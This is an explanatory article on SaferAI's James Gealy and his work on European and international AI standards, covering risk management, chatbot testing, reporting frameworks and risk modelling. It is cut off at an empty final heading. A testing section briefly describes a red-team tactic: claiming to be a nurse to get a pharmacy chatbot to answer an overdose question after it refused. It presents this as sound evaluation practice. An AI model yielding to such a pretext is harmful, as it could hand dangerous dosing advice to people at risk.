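# James Gealy and his work on AI safety standards

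## From spacecraft testing to SaferAI

James Gealy leads standardisation at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing risks from artificial intelligence (AI). According to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* page, he is co-project leader of a European standard on AI risk management and editor of an international specification on testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He also edits an exploratory international project on AI safety.

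### What standards are and who writes them

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Its drafters have to reach consensus, and a recognised body has to approve it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes standards as a record of practices that industries have worked out over decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) every three to twelve. Some standards serve a single industry, such as ISO 14971, which makers of medical devices use to manage the risks of their products. ISO 31000 offers any organisation guidance on risk.

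Following a standard is normally voluntary, but EU law can give companies a strong incentive to do so. For example, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk and requires the company selling it to manage the risks. That duty is written in general terms, so the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to specify what it means in practice. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to make its own case that it complies with the law.

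This makes the drafting very important. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) argue that the standards need to be detailed enough to give legal clarity and flexible enough to cope with new technology. These aims are in tension because a very exact test for today's systems may make little sense for the next ones.

Gealy works in two committees that draft AI standards, one European and one international. The European one is JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. The international one is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts suitable international standards, including those from SC 42, and focuses its own drafting on what European law and markets need.

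A project leader steers a draft through the committee, while an editor maintains the text and adds what the committee has decided. Neither can settle the content alone. A subcommittee can back an editor before its members approve the project, as ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024) did in a resolution passed in Versailles. The subcommittee asked for a twelve-week ballot on whether to start a standard for describing machine learning models, backed Wanzhong Ma of China as editor, and chose a working group for the project. Both choices depended on members approving the project in the ballot.

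### Fifteen years in the space industry

Gealy came to standards from engineering. The fullest public account of his career is *James Gealy*, his profile on the AI site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. According to the profile, he spent fifteen years in the US and European space industries. He interned at NASA, trained satellite operators, and worked on testing and launching spacecraft that carry supplies to the International Space Station. More recently, he helped defence contractors improve the cybersecurity of the infrastructure they use to test spacecraft.

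According to the podcast page *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), from the London group Z/Yen, Gealy is an electrical engineer who worked in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman, a US aerospace and defence company, and at Airbus. Z/Yen also credits him with practical experience in quality and risk management, technical procedure writing and information security.

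Neither page gives dates for these jobs, a job title more exact than "electrical engineer", or the employer for each task. Northrop Grumman and Airbus have both built cargo craft for the space station, so the company names do not show where he did the resupply work.

Z/Yen also names the Challenger disaster as an inspiration for his contribution to AI standards, but doesn't say which lesson he took from it. Challenger was the NASA space shuttle lost in 1986 with all seven of its crew. Investigators found that cold at launch time had caused an O-ring, a rubber seal, to fail in one of the booster rockets, as Science Friday recounted for the fortieth anniversary. The decision to launch has become a standard case in safety training. According to Chemical Processing's *Challenger Disaster 40 Years Later*, managers went ahead because engineers who were worried about the seals could not prove that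 the launch was dangerous. This put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because missing data then counted in favour of launching, when it would have been a reason to wait if managers had been required to prove that the launch was safe. Chemical Processing adds that complex data failed to persuade the people in charge, whereas a later demonstration with an O-ring in ice water made the problem obvious, and that a formal right to stop an unsafe operation is of little use to engineers who do not feel safe using it.

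### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Some of this experience, such as writing test procedures, transfers directly to AI standards. A good procedure specifies the equipment, the order of the steps and the reading that counts as a pass before the test begins. Someone who had no part in writing it should be able to run it and get the same result. Standards for testing AI need to be repeatable in the same way, or two laboratories could follow the same document and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

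Risk management carries over as a sequence of steps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper with Gealy among its 29 authors, set out five:

1. Planning fixes the scope of the work, its objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk. A safety goal at this stage might be that "no single failure shall cause loss of life".
2. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them.
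3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
4. Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria and leads to a decision.
5. Mitigation reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

Challenger illustrates why the order matters. Setting criteria first gives a team a standard to check its decisions against when the schedule is tight, whereas a team that waits can adjust the criteria to fit the result it wants.

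"Risk" has two meanings in this literature. In ISO 31000, it is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to writing safety into standards, it combines the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk well in the ISO 31000 sense, protecting its profits and reputation, while doing little for the people its product might hurt. The European standard Gealy co-leads is about harm to people. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* says the standard covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks that organisations themselves face.

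Information security is less obviously linked to testing, but an intruder who can alter the test equipment can alter the result, which makes a pass unreliable. AI tests have a similar weakness, because if the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to intended use. A cargo spacecraft has one job, and its engineers know what it will dock with. People use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything, and its abilities depend on the wording of the request, the tools connected to it and the software around it. Planning is supposed to begin with the intended use, which is hard to define for such a model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues add that developers must also consider foreseeable misuse, but that methods for anticipating it are still immature and most organisations do not list misuse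 scenarios systematically.

Measurement is another weak point. An engineer can test a part many times under known conditions and estimate how often it fails, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. The 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues compared general risk management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. These frameworks are the companies' own published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and many set thresholds that require the company to add protections when a model becomes capable enough at some dangerous task. But the frameworks often leave unclear how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of actual harm, so a company can find that a model has become more capable without knowing how much more dangerous it is.

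The older standards also have gaps. They are often abstract, their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind, and their five-year review cycle is slow for a field where companies replace their models within months. According to the memo, the company frameworks also have useful features that are missing or rare in the general risk standards, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and stress tests by outside parties. The memo recommends combining the discipline of the standards with the specific mechanisms the companies have invented.

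The sequence of steps and the habit of writing things down seem to be what an engineer from an older industry can offer AI safety. Both transfer well, but most of the numbers that make the steps precise in spaceflight do not exist yet for AI. These are group findings, and the 2026 paper carries a notice that its authors do not necessarily endorse every part of it, so the findings are an uncertain guide to Gealy's own views.

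### SaferAI

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. He had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, which runs courses on responsible AI. SaferAI's central idea is that AI companies should manage risk the way other dangerous industries do, and it pursues this through standards, company ratings and risk modelling. It has also worked on the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

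The ratings have drawn the most press attention. In July 2025 SaferAI scored AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that 0% on a criterion meant the framework did not mention the principle, and 100% meant exemplary implementation. No company came close to strong risk management, including Anthropic, which presents itself as careful about safety. In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI published a study of twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them and govern the process. Gealy is not one of the study's authors. The scores measure what each company commits to in its documents, and its conduct could be better or worse.

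Risk modelling tries to quantify the harm an AI system could cause. SaferAI has concentrated on cyberattacks and how language models might help attackers. Campos (2025) said in an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that SaferAI also advises governments and companies, and that it co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI therefore helps to write such frameworks as well as grading them, which readers of its ratings should probably keep in mind.

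SaferAI's leadership has changed. Campos was still chief executive in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a conference biography, and he still spoke of running the organisation in his August talk. His undated OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, now lists him as founder and board member. Henry Papadatos is managing director. He led the creation of the company ratings and previously did technical research on language models at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his OECD profile, *Henry Papadatos*. Chloé Touzet, a former OECD policy researcher, is head of policy, according to her profile, *Chloé Touzet*. Malcolm Murray has been head of research since September 2024, according to The Org's *Malcolm Murray*, after eight years at the research and advisory firm Gartner, where he oversaw work on risk and audit. He was also a chapter lead for the 2026 edition of the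 International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

No public source gives Gealy's reasons for joining this team or the date he joined. It was at some point in the roughly two years between SaferAI's founding and October 2025, by which time he was publishing under its name. His title varies by source. He is "Head of Standardisation" on the OECD's site, "Standardization Lead" for both the AI Standards Hub and Z/Yen, and "Head of Standards" on Manifund, a website where grant-makers fund projects in public. Nothing suggests that these are different jobs. Manifund also places his earlier engineering career in aviation, but his OECD profile and the podcast page, which are more specific, both describe work on spacecraft.

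Adam Gleave, a grant-maker on Manifund, assessed SaferAI on the site when Campos was still executive director. He wrote that it had quickly become a reputable and informed source on AI risk management and standards, with a varied team and good connections among policymakers. He gave it most of his remaining budget of about $125,000, but did not claim that this was the best use of the money, since he had not searched widely for alternatives. He had no significant relationship with the team beyond talking to Campos about twice a year at conferences.

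His main worry was management. SaferAI was growing fast under inexperienced leaders while working on standards, ratings and policy advice at the same time, and he expected this to cause problems. The team told him it meant to narrow its focus over the following six months. According to the project description on the same page, many of the staff were junior, and the experienced ones had mostly gained their experience in parallel fields such as aviation standards, a concern that applies directly to Gealy. The team had all the skills among its members, but combining them would take a lot of coordination. The description also warns that AI companies lobby hard against safety standards proposed by civil society, so many of SaferAI's projects could fail even if the team did them well.

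## Co-leading the European AI risk management standard

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it, to run a risk management system for it. The article lists the steps but does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how much testing is enough. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, the standard that Gealy co-leads should make Article 9 easier to apply. To do this, it needs requirements that a provider can follow and an assessor can check. For recruitment software, the assessor is normally the provider itself, because the Act lets providers of this software check their own compliance before they sell it. Authorities can ask for the records later, so outsiders must be able to understand them.

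### Article 9 in a worked example

In a hypothetical example that is not from the standard, a company sells software that ranks job applications. The company trained the software on past hiring decisions, in which recruiters tended to reject people with career gaps, and the software learned to do the same. More women than men in the applicant pool have taken time off to care for children, so the software ranks women below equally qualified men.

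The first step under Article 9 is to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The public draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to that hazard. Here the hazard is the learned penalty for career gaps. The hazardous situation arises when a recruiter reads only the top of the ranking, and the harm is discrimination. The distinction is useful because the company can either remove the penalty or change how recruiters use the list.

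The company then estimates and evaluates the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended use might be to help a recruiter who reads every application, while a foreseeable misuse would be to reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. Suppose the company tests the software on 500 men and 500 women with equal qualifications, and 150 men (30%) and 90 women (18%) reach the group that a recruiter would interview. Women then get through at 60% of the men's rate, so the software fails if the company decided beforehand that anything under 90% was unacceptable.

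Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with the risk. The company must first eliminate or reduce it through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give customers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The company could stop the software from using career gaps, though part-time work or the wording of a CV may convey the same information. It could also disable automatic rejection. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so it does not cover a recruiter's own prejudice at the interview.

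The company has to test the software before release, against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. On a fresh set of applications, the retrained software might put through 28% of the men and 26% of the women. The ratio is now about 93%, which passes. The company still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. For example, a good average for women can hide a bad result for women over fifty. Under Article 9, providers must also consider children and other vulnerable groups. In the draft standard, these groups can include people whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, which could describe many job applicants.

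The duty continues after the sale. If a hospital starts using the software to hire nurses and the gap reopens, the company has to add that information to its analysis and repeat the steps.

### What the draft leaves to the provider

The draft is from May 2026 and is about 70 pages long. It covers all the steps above, as well as management responsibilities, staff competence and a risk management file, which holds the records. Much of it comes from product safety. It takes its definition of the file from ISO 14971, the medical device standard, and that of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51.

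The draft's most important choice is to leave the levels of acceptable risk to providers, who must establish objective criteria for them. In the example, a competitor could choose 80% where the first company chose 90%, and both might be following the standard. This is reasonable because no single number would suit both recruitment and border control. But it makes the job harder for the assessor, who must judge whether a company's reasons for its threshold are good. The European Commission plans to review the finished standards against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. An annex on the evidence behind acceptability criteria may help, but annexes of this kind add no requirements.

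Fundamental rights are even harder to fit in. Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health or rights. Interference doesn't have to cause any loss. Reading someone's private data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens. The draft also distinguishes qualified rights, which the law can limit under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. It is hard to say what level of risk to an absolute right would be acceptable, so the usual method of weighing probability against severity may not work for absolute rights.

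### Why JTC 21 did not use the ISO standards

International guidance on AI risk already existed, and JTC 21's Working Group 2 has a European edition of it. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* describes it as guidance that any organisation developing or using AI can adapt to its own context. Such guidance is useful inside a company, but it contains no requirements for an assessor to check.

More fundamentally, ISO 31000 and the AI Act define "risk" differently. A company using the ISO 31000 definition could treat the biased ranking as a risk of being sued, and might even call that risk small because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Under Article 9, the discrimination itself is the harm, whether or not anyone sues.

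The Commission similarly judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for meeting the Act's separate duty on quality management under Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the system. The objection to the concept of risk applies at least as strongly to Article 9.

In 2024 JTC 21 decided against developing the risk standard jointly with ISO and IEC, although it works with them on other documents, such as a classification of AI methods. A separate European text can follow the Act closely, but companies that sell worldwide may have to work with two sets of documents.

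### From first draft to public enquiry

The project began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. It belongs to Working Group 2, which handles operational matters. Renaud di Francesco chaired the task group in charge of the standard until he died suddenly at the end of 2024. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described him as an effective leader who could steer complex discussions with humour.

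Gealy shares the project leader's role, though Z/Yen describes his job as co-editing the standard. No public source names his co-leader, gives the date he took the role, or says that he succeeded di Francesco, whose post had a different title.

The work was slow. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. In November, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the risk management group was still working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" and was also clarifying which organisations the standard applied to. To save time it had set aside material for a catalogue of risks, which Working Group 2 planned to take up again in 2026.

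ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the group finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, opened on 7 May 2026 under the number prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft and "EN" a European standard). It opened almost fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 listed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*.

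The comment period ended on 1 July in Sweden and 9 July in Finland, according to the national standards bodies, SIS (2026) and SFS (2026). Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which gives no reason for the later dates. No result of the enquiry vote is public.

Normally the committee resolves the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI Act drafts to skip that vote if the enquiry goes well, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, but the project has missed its dates before. The Commission also has to approve the text and cite it in the Official Journal.

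The enquiry on the quality management standard from the same working group closed in January 2026, and the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). If the risk standard took as long from the end of the German comment period, its citation would come around August 2027.

That would be just in time for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the EU postponed when it amended the Act in 2026, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, but the amended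 Act sets fixed dates. A provider could therefore face the duties before the standard is ready, and would then have to show compliance some other way.

### Getting into the room

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which appoints them to its delegation. Some European associations take part directly, including ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers and Small Business Standards for smaller companies. SaferAI uses the national route. JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. ETUC reported that SaferAI's representatives attended "as part of their national delegations", but did not name them or their countries.

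The experts work by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point, though not everyone has to agree. A project leader can organise the discussion, suggest which comments to consider together and propose wording that both sides might accept. This gives Gealy some influence, because people tend to argue about the text in front of them, but he cannot settle the content alone.

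The working documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which passages Gealy wrote, which arguments he won or which he lost.

### Complaints about industry influence, secrecy and delay

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public cannot see who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

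The Commission replied in February 2026 that it is reasonable for industry to play a central part because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey of JTC 21's participants in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the Commission admits that it has no official statistics and that the membership list omits employers, so it cannot check the survey against the list. It also does not say whether the "independents" include consultants, who were one of the complainant's main worries. A count of experts also does not measure who has the time to attend every meeting and write hundreds of comments.

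The leadership of Gealy's own working group is better evidence against complete control by large companies. Small Business Standards holds the convenor post, and a SaferAI employee co-leads one of the group's main projects. The EU also funds some of the organizations that counterbalance large companies, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for their work on all kinds of standards.

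In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The complainant wanted the same openness for the drafting, but the Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies' rules restrict working documents to people involved in the process, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what.

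In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether minutes and participant lists should be public too. She decided the complaint about secrecy on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

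The public enquiry is the main chance for outsiders to influence the standard. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a standards body. But the enquiry comes after the experts have settled most of the text, when large changes are difficult.

The Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. CEN and CENELEC answered in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* that they had taken measures to speed up the work and that several drafts were advancing.

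European standards are generally slow to develop. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. The risk standard would take about three years if it came out in March 2027, so it is late mainly relative to the AI Act's timetable. More openness could also slow the work, since every new participant can raise objections that the group has to answer.

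### High-risk systems and frontier models

The standard supports the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, for which the Commission had not requested any standards as of October 2026. The Commission points these developers to a Code of Practice, which it describes as a comparable tool. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards can provide a presumption of conformity.

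The EU's GPAI Code of Practice takes an approach to risk that is similar in some ways. It asks providers of models with systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) to decide who in the company is responsible for managing that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report compares these rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

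The European standard gives an organisation concerned mainly with frontier models an indirect way to influence them. If the company in the example built its software on a large language model, it would have to manage the risk of discrimination in the finished product, and might demand better information from the model's developer. But the standard would not require the developer to test whether the same model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a risk that falls under the Code.

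The standard could still serve as a model if the Commission later requests one for general-purpose AI. Its terms and sequence of steps would transfer fairly easily. Its definition of "state of the art" might be a problem, because it refers to generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. Many methods for assessing frontier models are still experimental, so a standard that used the same definition could leave out the newest ones.

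## Editing international standards on testing and safety

Gealy's international work is mostly about how to test AI systems. He edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which is Part 8 of the series *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. It covers software such as chatbots and summarisers, which take in text and write new text in reply. "TS" stands for technical specification, a type of document that ISO and IEC often use where a field is still developing.

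According to ISO, the document will contain definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing the quality of these systems, including their safety. It will also explain how to analyse, interpret and document the results. According to the original proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the project is needed because existing standards on AI testing apply to every kind of AI and so offer little specific help with systems whose output is open-ended. A tester can check a credit score against whether the borrower later repaid, but a chatbot can answer one question in thousands of acceptable ways. Testers have therefore invented their own methods, and companies have asked for common ones.

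Singapore's government announced that it had proposed the standard in EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), published on 20 April 2026 as it opened a plenary meeting of SC 42. The proposal builds on testing tools that Singapore had already developed, including a starter kit for applications based on language models. SmartCitiesWorld later reported that the plenary, with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, had discussed the proposal. The project had started on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, which also names the group responsible, Joint Working Group 2. SC 42 shares that group with SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering. No public source explains how Gealy became the editor.

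ISO lists the project at an early stage, 20.00, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. Another SC 42 project, on reporting AI incidents, gives an idea of the pace. According to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*, it started in July 2025, was also at stage 20.00, and had a target date of October 2027. A technical specification can take a shorter route than a full standard, but the member countries must still approve it. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, says that two other parts of the testing series have reached the publication stage and refer to its benchmarks.

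### What an editor does between drafts

Editing a standard happens in rounds. The editor circulates a draft, and experts and national bodies send back comments, usually tied to a particular clause and with suggested wording. The working group accepts, rejects or amends each comment. The editor then updates the draft and checks that no change in one clause contradicts another clause.

If one country wanted every test to use at least 500 prompts and another objected that small companies could not afford this, Gealy could suggest a compromise, such as requiring testers to justify the number they chose. He would also need to point out that the proposal is meant to describe what a good assessment must achieve without setting details such as a minimum number of prompts.

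Much of the remaining work is keeping the text consistent with other documents. The proposal lists more than ten, and the closest is ISO/IEC 23282, a document on evaluating language systems in general that a different joint working group is writing. If the two documents defined "benchmark" differently, a company could follow both and still not know what to do, so the plan is for Gealy's document to refer to ISO/IEC 23282 where the subjects overlap.

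### The choices a testing standard has to settle

Take a hypothetical pharmacy chain with a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The main worry is that it will recommend a dangerous dose.

The testers first have to decide whether to test the language model alone or the whole chatbot. The chatbot consists of a language model from an outside developer, hidden instructions from the pharmacy, a filter that blocks some answers, and a link to a database of products. A test of the model alone would miss the protection from the filter and any mistakes in the database. The specification is about systems, which suggests testing the whole chatbot. But the developer may update the model next month, so the result only holds for the version tested.

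Testers then need prompts. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so two laboratories can ask the same questions and compare scores. In red teaming, the tester adapts to the system's answers. If the chatbot refuses a question about overdoses, for example, the tester might claim to be a nurse and try again. This tends to find failures that no prepared question covers, but it is harder to repeat. BSI's text treats the two methods as complementary and proposes to describe the strengths and limits of each. It restricts red teaming to attacks made through prompts, which excludes data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model inversion (reconstructing that data from the model).

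Someone also has to grade the answers. Pharmacists would be good at it, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. Another language model could grade thousands of answers cheaply, but even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If the model wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, 200 answers will produce about two false alarms, which could be most of the failures in the report. It makes sense for a person to check every answer the model flags and a sample of those it passes, since it will also miss some harmful answers.

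Finally, the testers need to record enough for someone else to repeat the work: the prompts, the version of the system, its settings, the grading rules and the attacks that failed. But publishing a full list of successful attacks would help attackers, and a developer could train the next model to pass the published prompts without making it safer in general.

### A worked example: three failures in 200 attempts

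If a red team makes 200 attempts to get dangerous advice from the pharmacy's chatbot and succeeds three times, the observed failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. These example numbers do not come from the draft.

With so few failures, luck has a large effect on this number. The simplest way to express the uncertainty is to take 1.5% and add and subtract a margin of error, but here that gives a range from about −0.2% to 3.2%, and a failure rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval is a better method for rare events. For *x* failures in *n* attempts, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

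(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the true rate for this kind of attack could plausibly be a third of what the team observed or almost three times as high. If a competing chatbot failed eight times out of 200, a rate of 4%, the test would still be too small to show with much confidence that it was worse. With ten times as many attempts and the same failure rate, the interval for the first chatbot would shrink to about 1.1% to 2.1%.

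The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which red-team attempts often are not. The 200 attempts might be 20 ideas with ten variations each, which would provide less evidence than 200 independent attempts. More importantly, the interval does not account for attacks that the team did not try. If nobody tested prompts in another language, the failure rate in that language could be 50% and the result would be the same.

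Even an accurate 1.5% can be misleading, because it is a rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of working, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

The decision not to set a minimum number of prompts is therefore a trade-off. As with the risk thresholds in the European standard, no single number would suit every system. But a company could make 20 attempts, find no failures and report a rate of 0%, even though the Wilson interval would extend to about 16%. Requiring companies to report the number of attempts and the uncertainty would make results much more comparable, which is one of the project's aims, without forcing everyone to run the same test.

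### The exploratory project on AI safety

Gealy also leads a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. In May 2026, Z/Yen described it as new. There is no public draft or scope, so it is unclear whether the project would cover frontier models specifically, or what "safety" would include.

The title is broader than that of the testing specification. A model, the system built on it and the way someone uses it can each be dangerous, and a different company may be responsible for each. In the pharmacy example, the developer controls the model, while the pharmacy controls the filter and decides whether customers can use the chatbot without speaking to a pharmacist. A standard that divided up these responsibilities would be useful, but no public source confirms that this is the plan.

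A preliminary work item lets experts explore whether a document is worth writing. To go further, someone must submit a formal proposal, and member countries must vote for it and commit experts to the work. An unrelated project, on writing traditional Mongolian script in Latin letters, was at this stage in October 2026, with members voting on whether to approve it as a new work item, according to ASIS&T's *Standards Committee Activities 2026* (2026). If Gealy's project passes such a ballot, it will still have to go through drafting, comments and later votes. It could also end without producing a standard.

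### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. They then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies follow it. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire built around the code's 11 actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations describe how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes the answers.

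The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* shows that the first batch of reports came from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. The OECD (2025) analysed the 25 reports that the first round eventually produced and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. The organisations describe their own work in these reports, and those with the worst practices have little reason to volunteer one.

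Version 2.0 came out in 2026 after a pilot. It has a simpler form and is open to companies that use or supply advanced AI, as well as those that develop it. IT-Online reported that it focuses particularly on small and medium-sized businesses. Organisations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD said it would use those received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

Z/Yen says that Gealy has been contributing to the framework but does not specify which parts. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists SaferAI among the 17 organisations in the task force that informed the original version, but does not name individuals. Most of the others were technology companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon Web Services. None of those three was in the first batch of reports, as participation is voluntary even for companies that helped to design the framework.

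### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

A reporting framework can show that a company tests for dangerous capabilities, but not how much harm those capabilities would cause. SaferAI uses risk modelling to try to estimate that harm. Gealy did not co-write the main papers on the method, but he has discussed it publicly.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose a scenario, break it into parts they can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Next they choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each part. Finally, they combine the estimates in a simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the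 result.

For example, if 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage from each success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $27 million. No single change is larger than 50%, but together they almost triple the expected damage. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

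Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The estimates rose significantly again for a system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. However, nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, and the team used language models to simulate experts at a larger scale. The simulated experts often predicted less additional harm than the humans did, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder. The team advises against using the paper's exact numbers for decisions. For now, the paper is useful because people who disagree can point to the estimate they reject.

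Gealy is a co-author of *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a related memo that came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford. It recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance what protections each tier requires. It describes cybersecurity as a good place to start because records of past attacks are available for comparison, and minor AI-enabled harms will probably appear before major ones. The memo expresses more doubt about putting numbers on loss of control or damage to fundamental rights, and suggests using detailed scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain.

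### The podcast and the Glasgow panel

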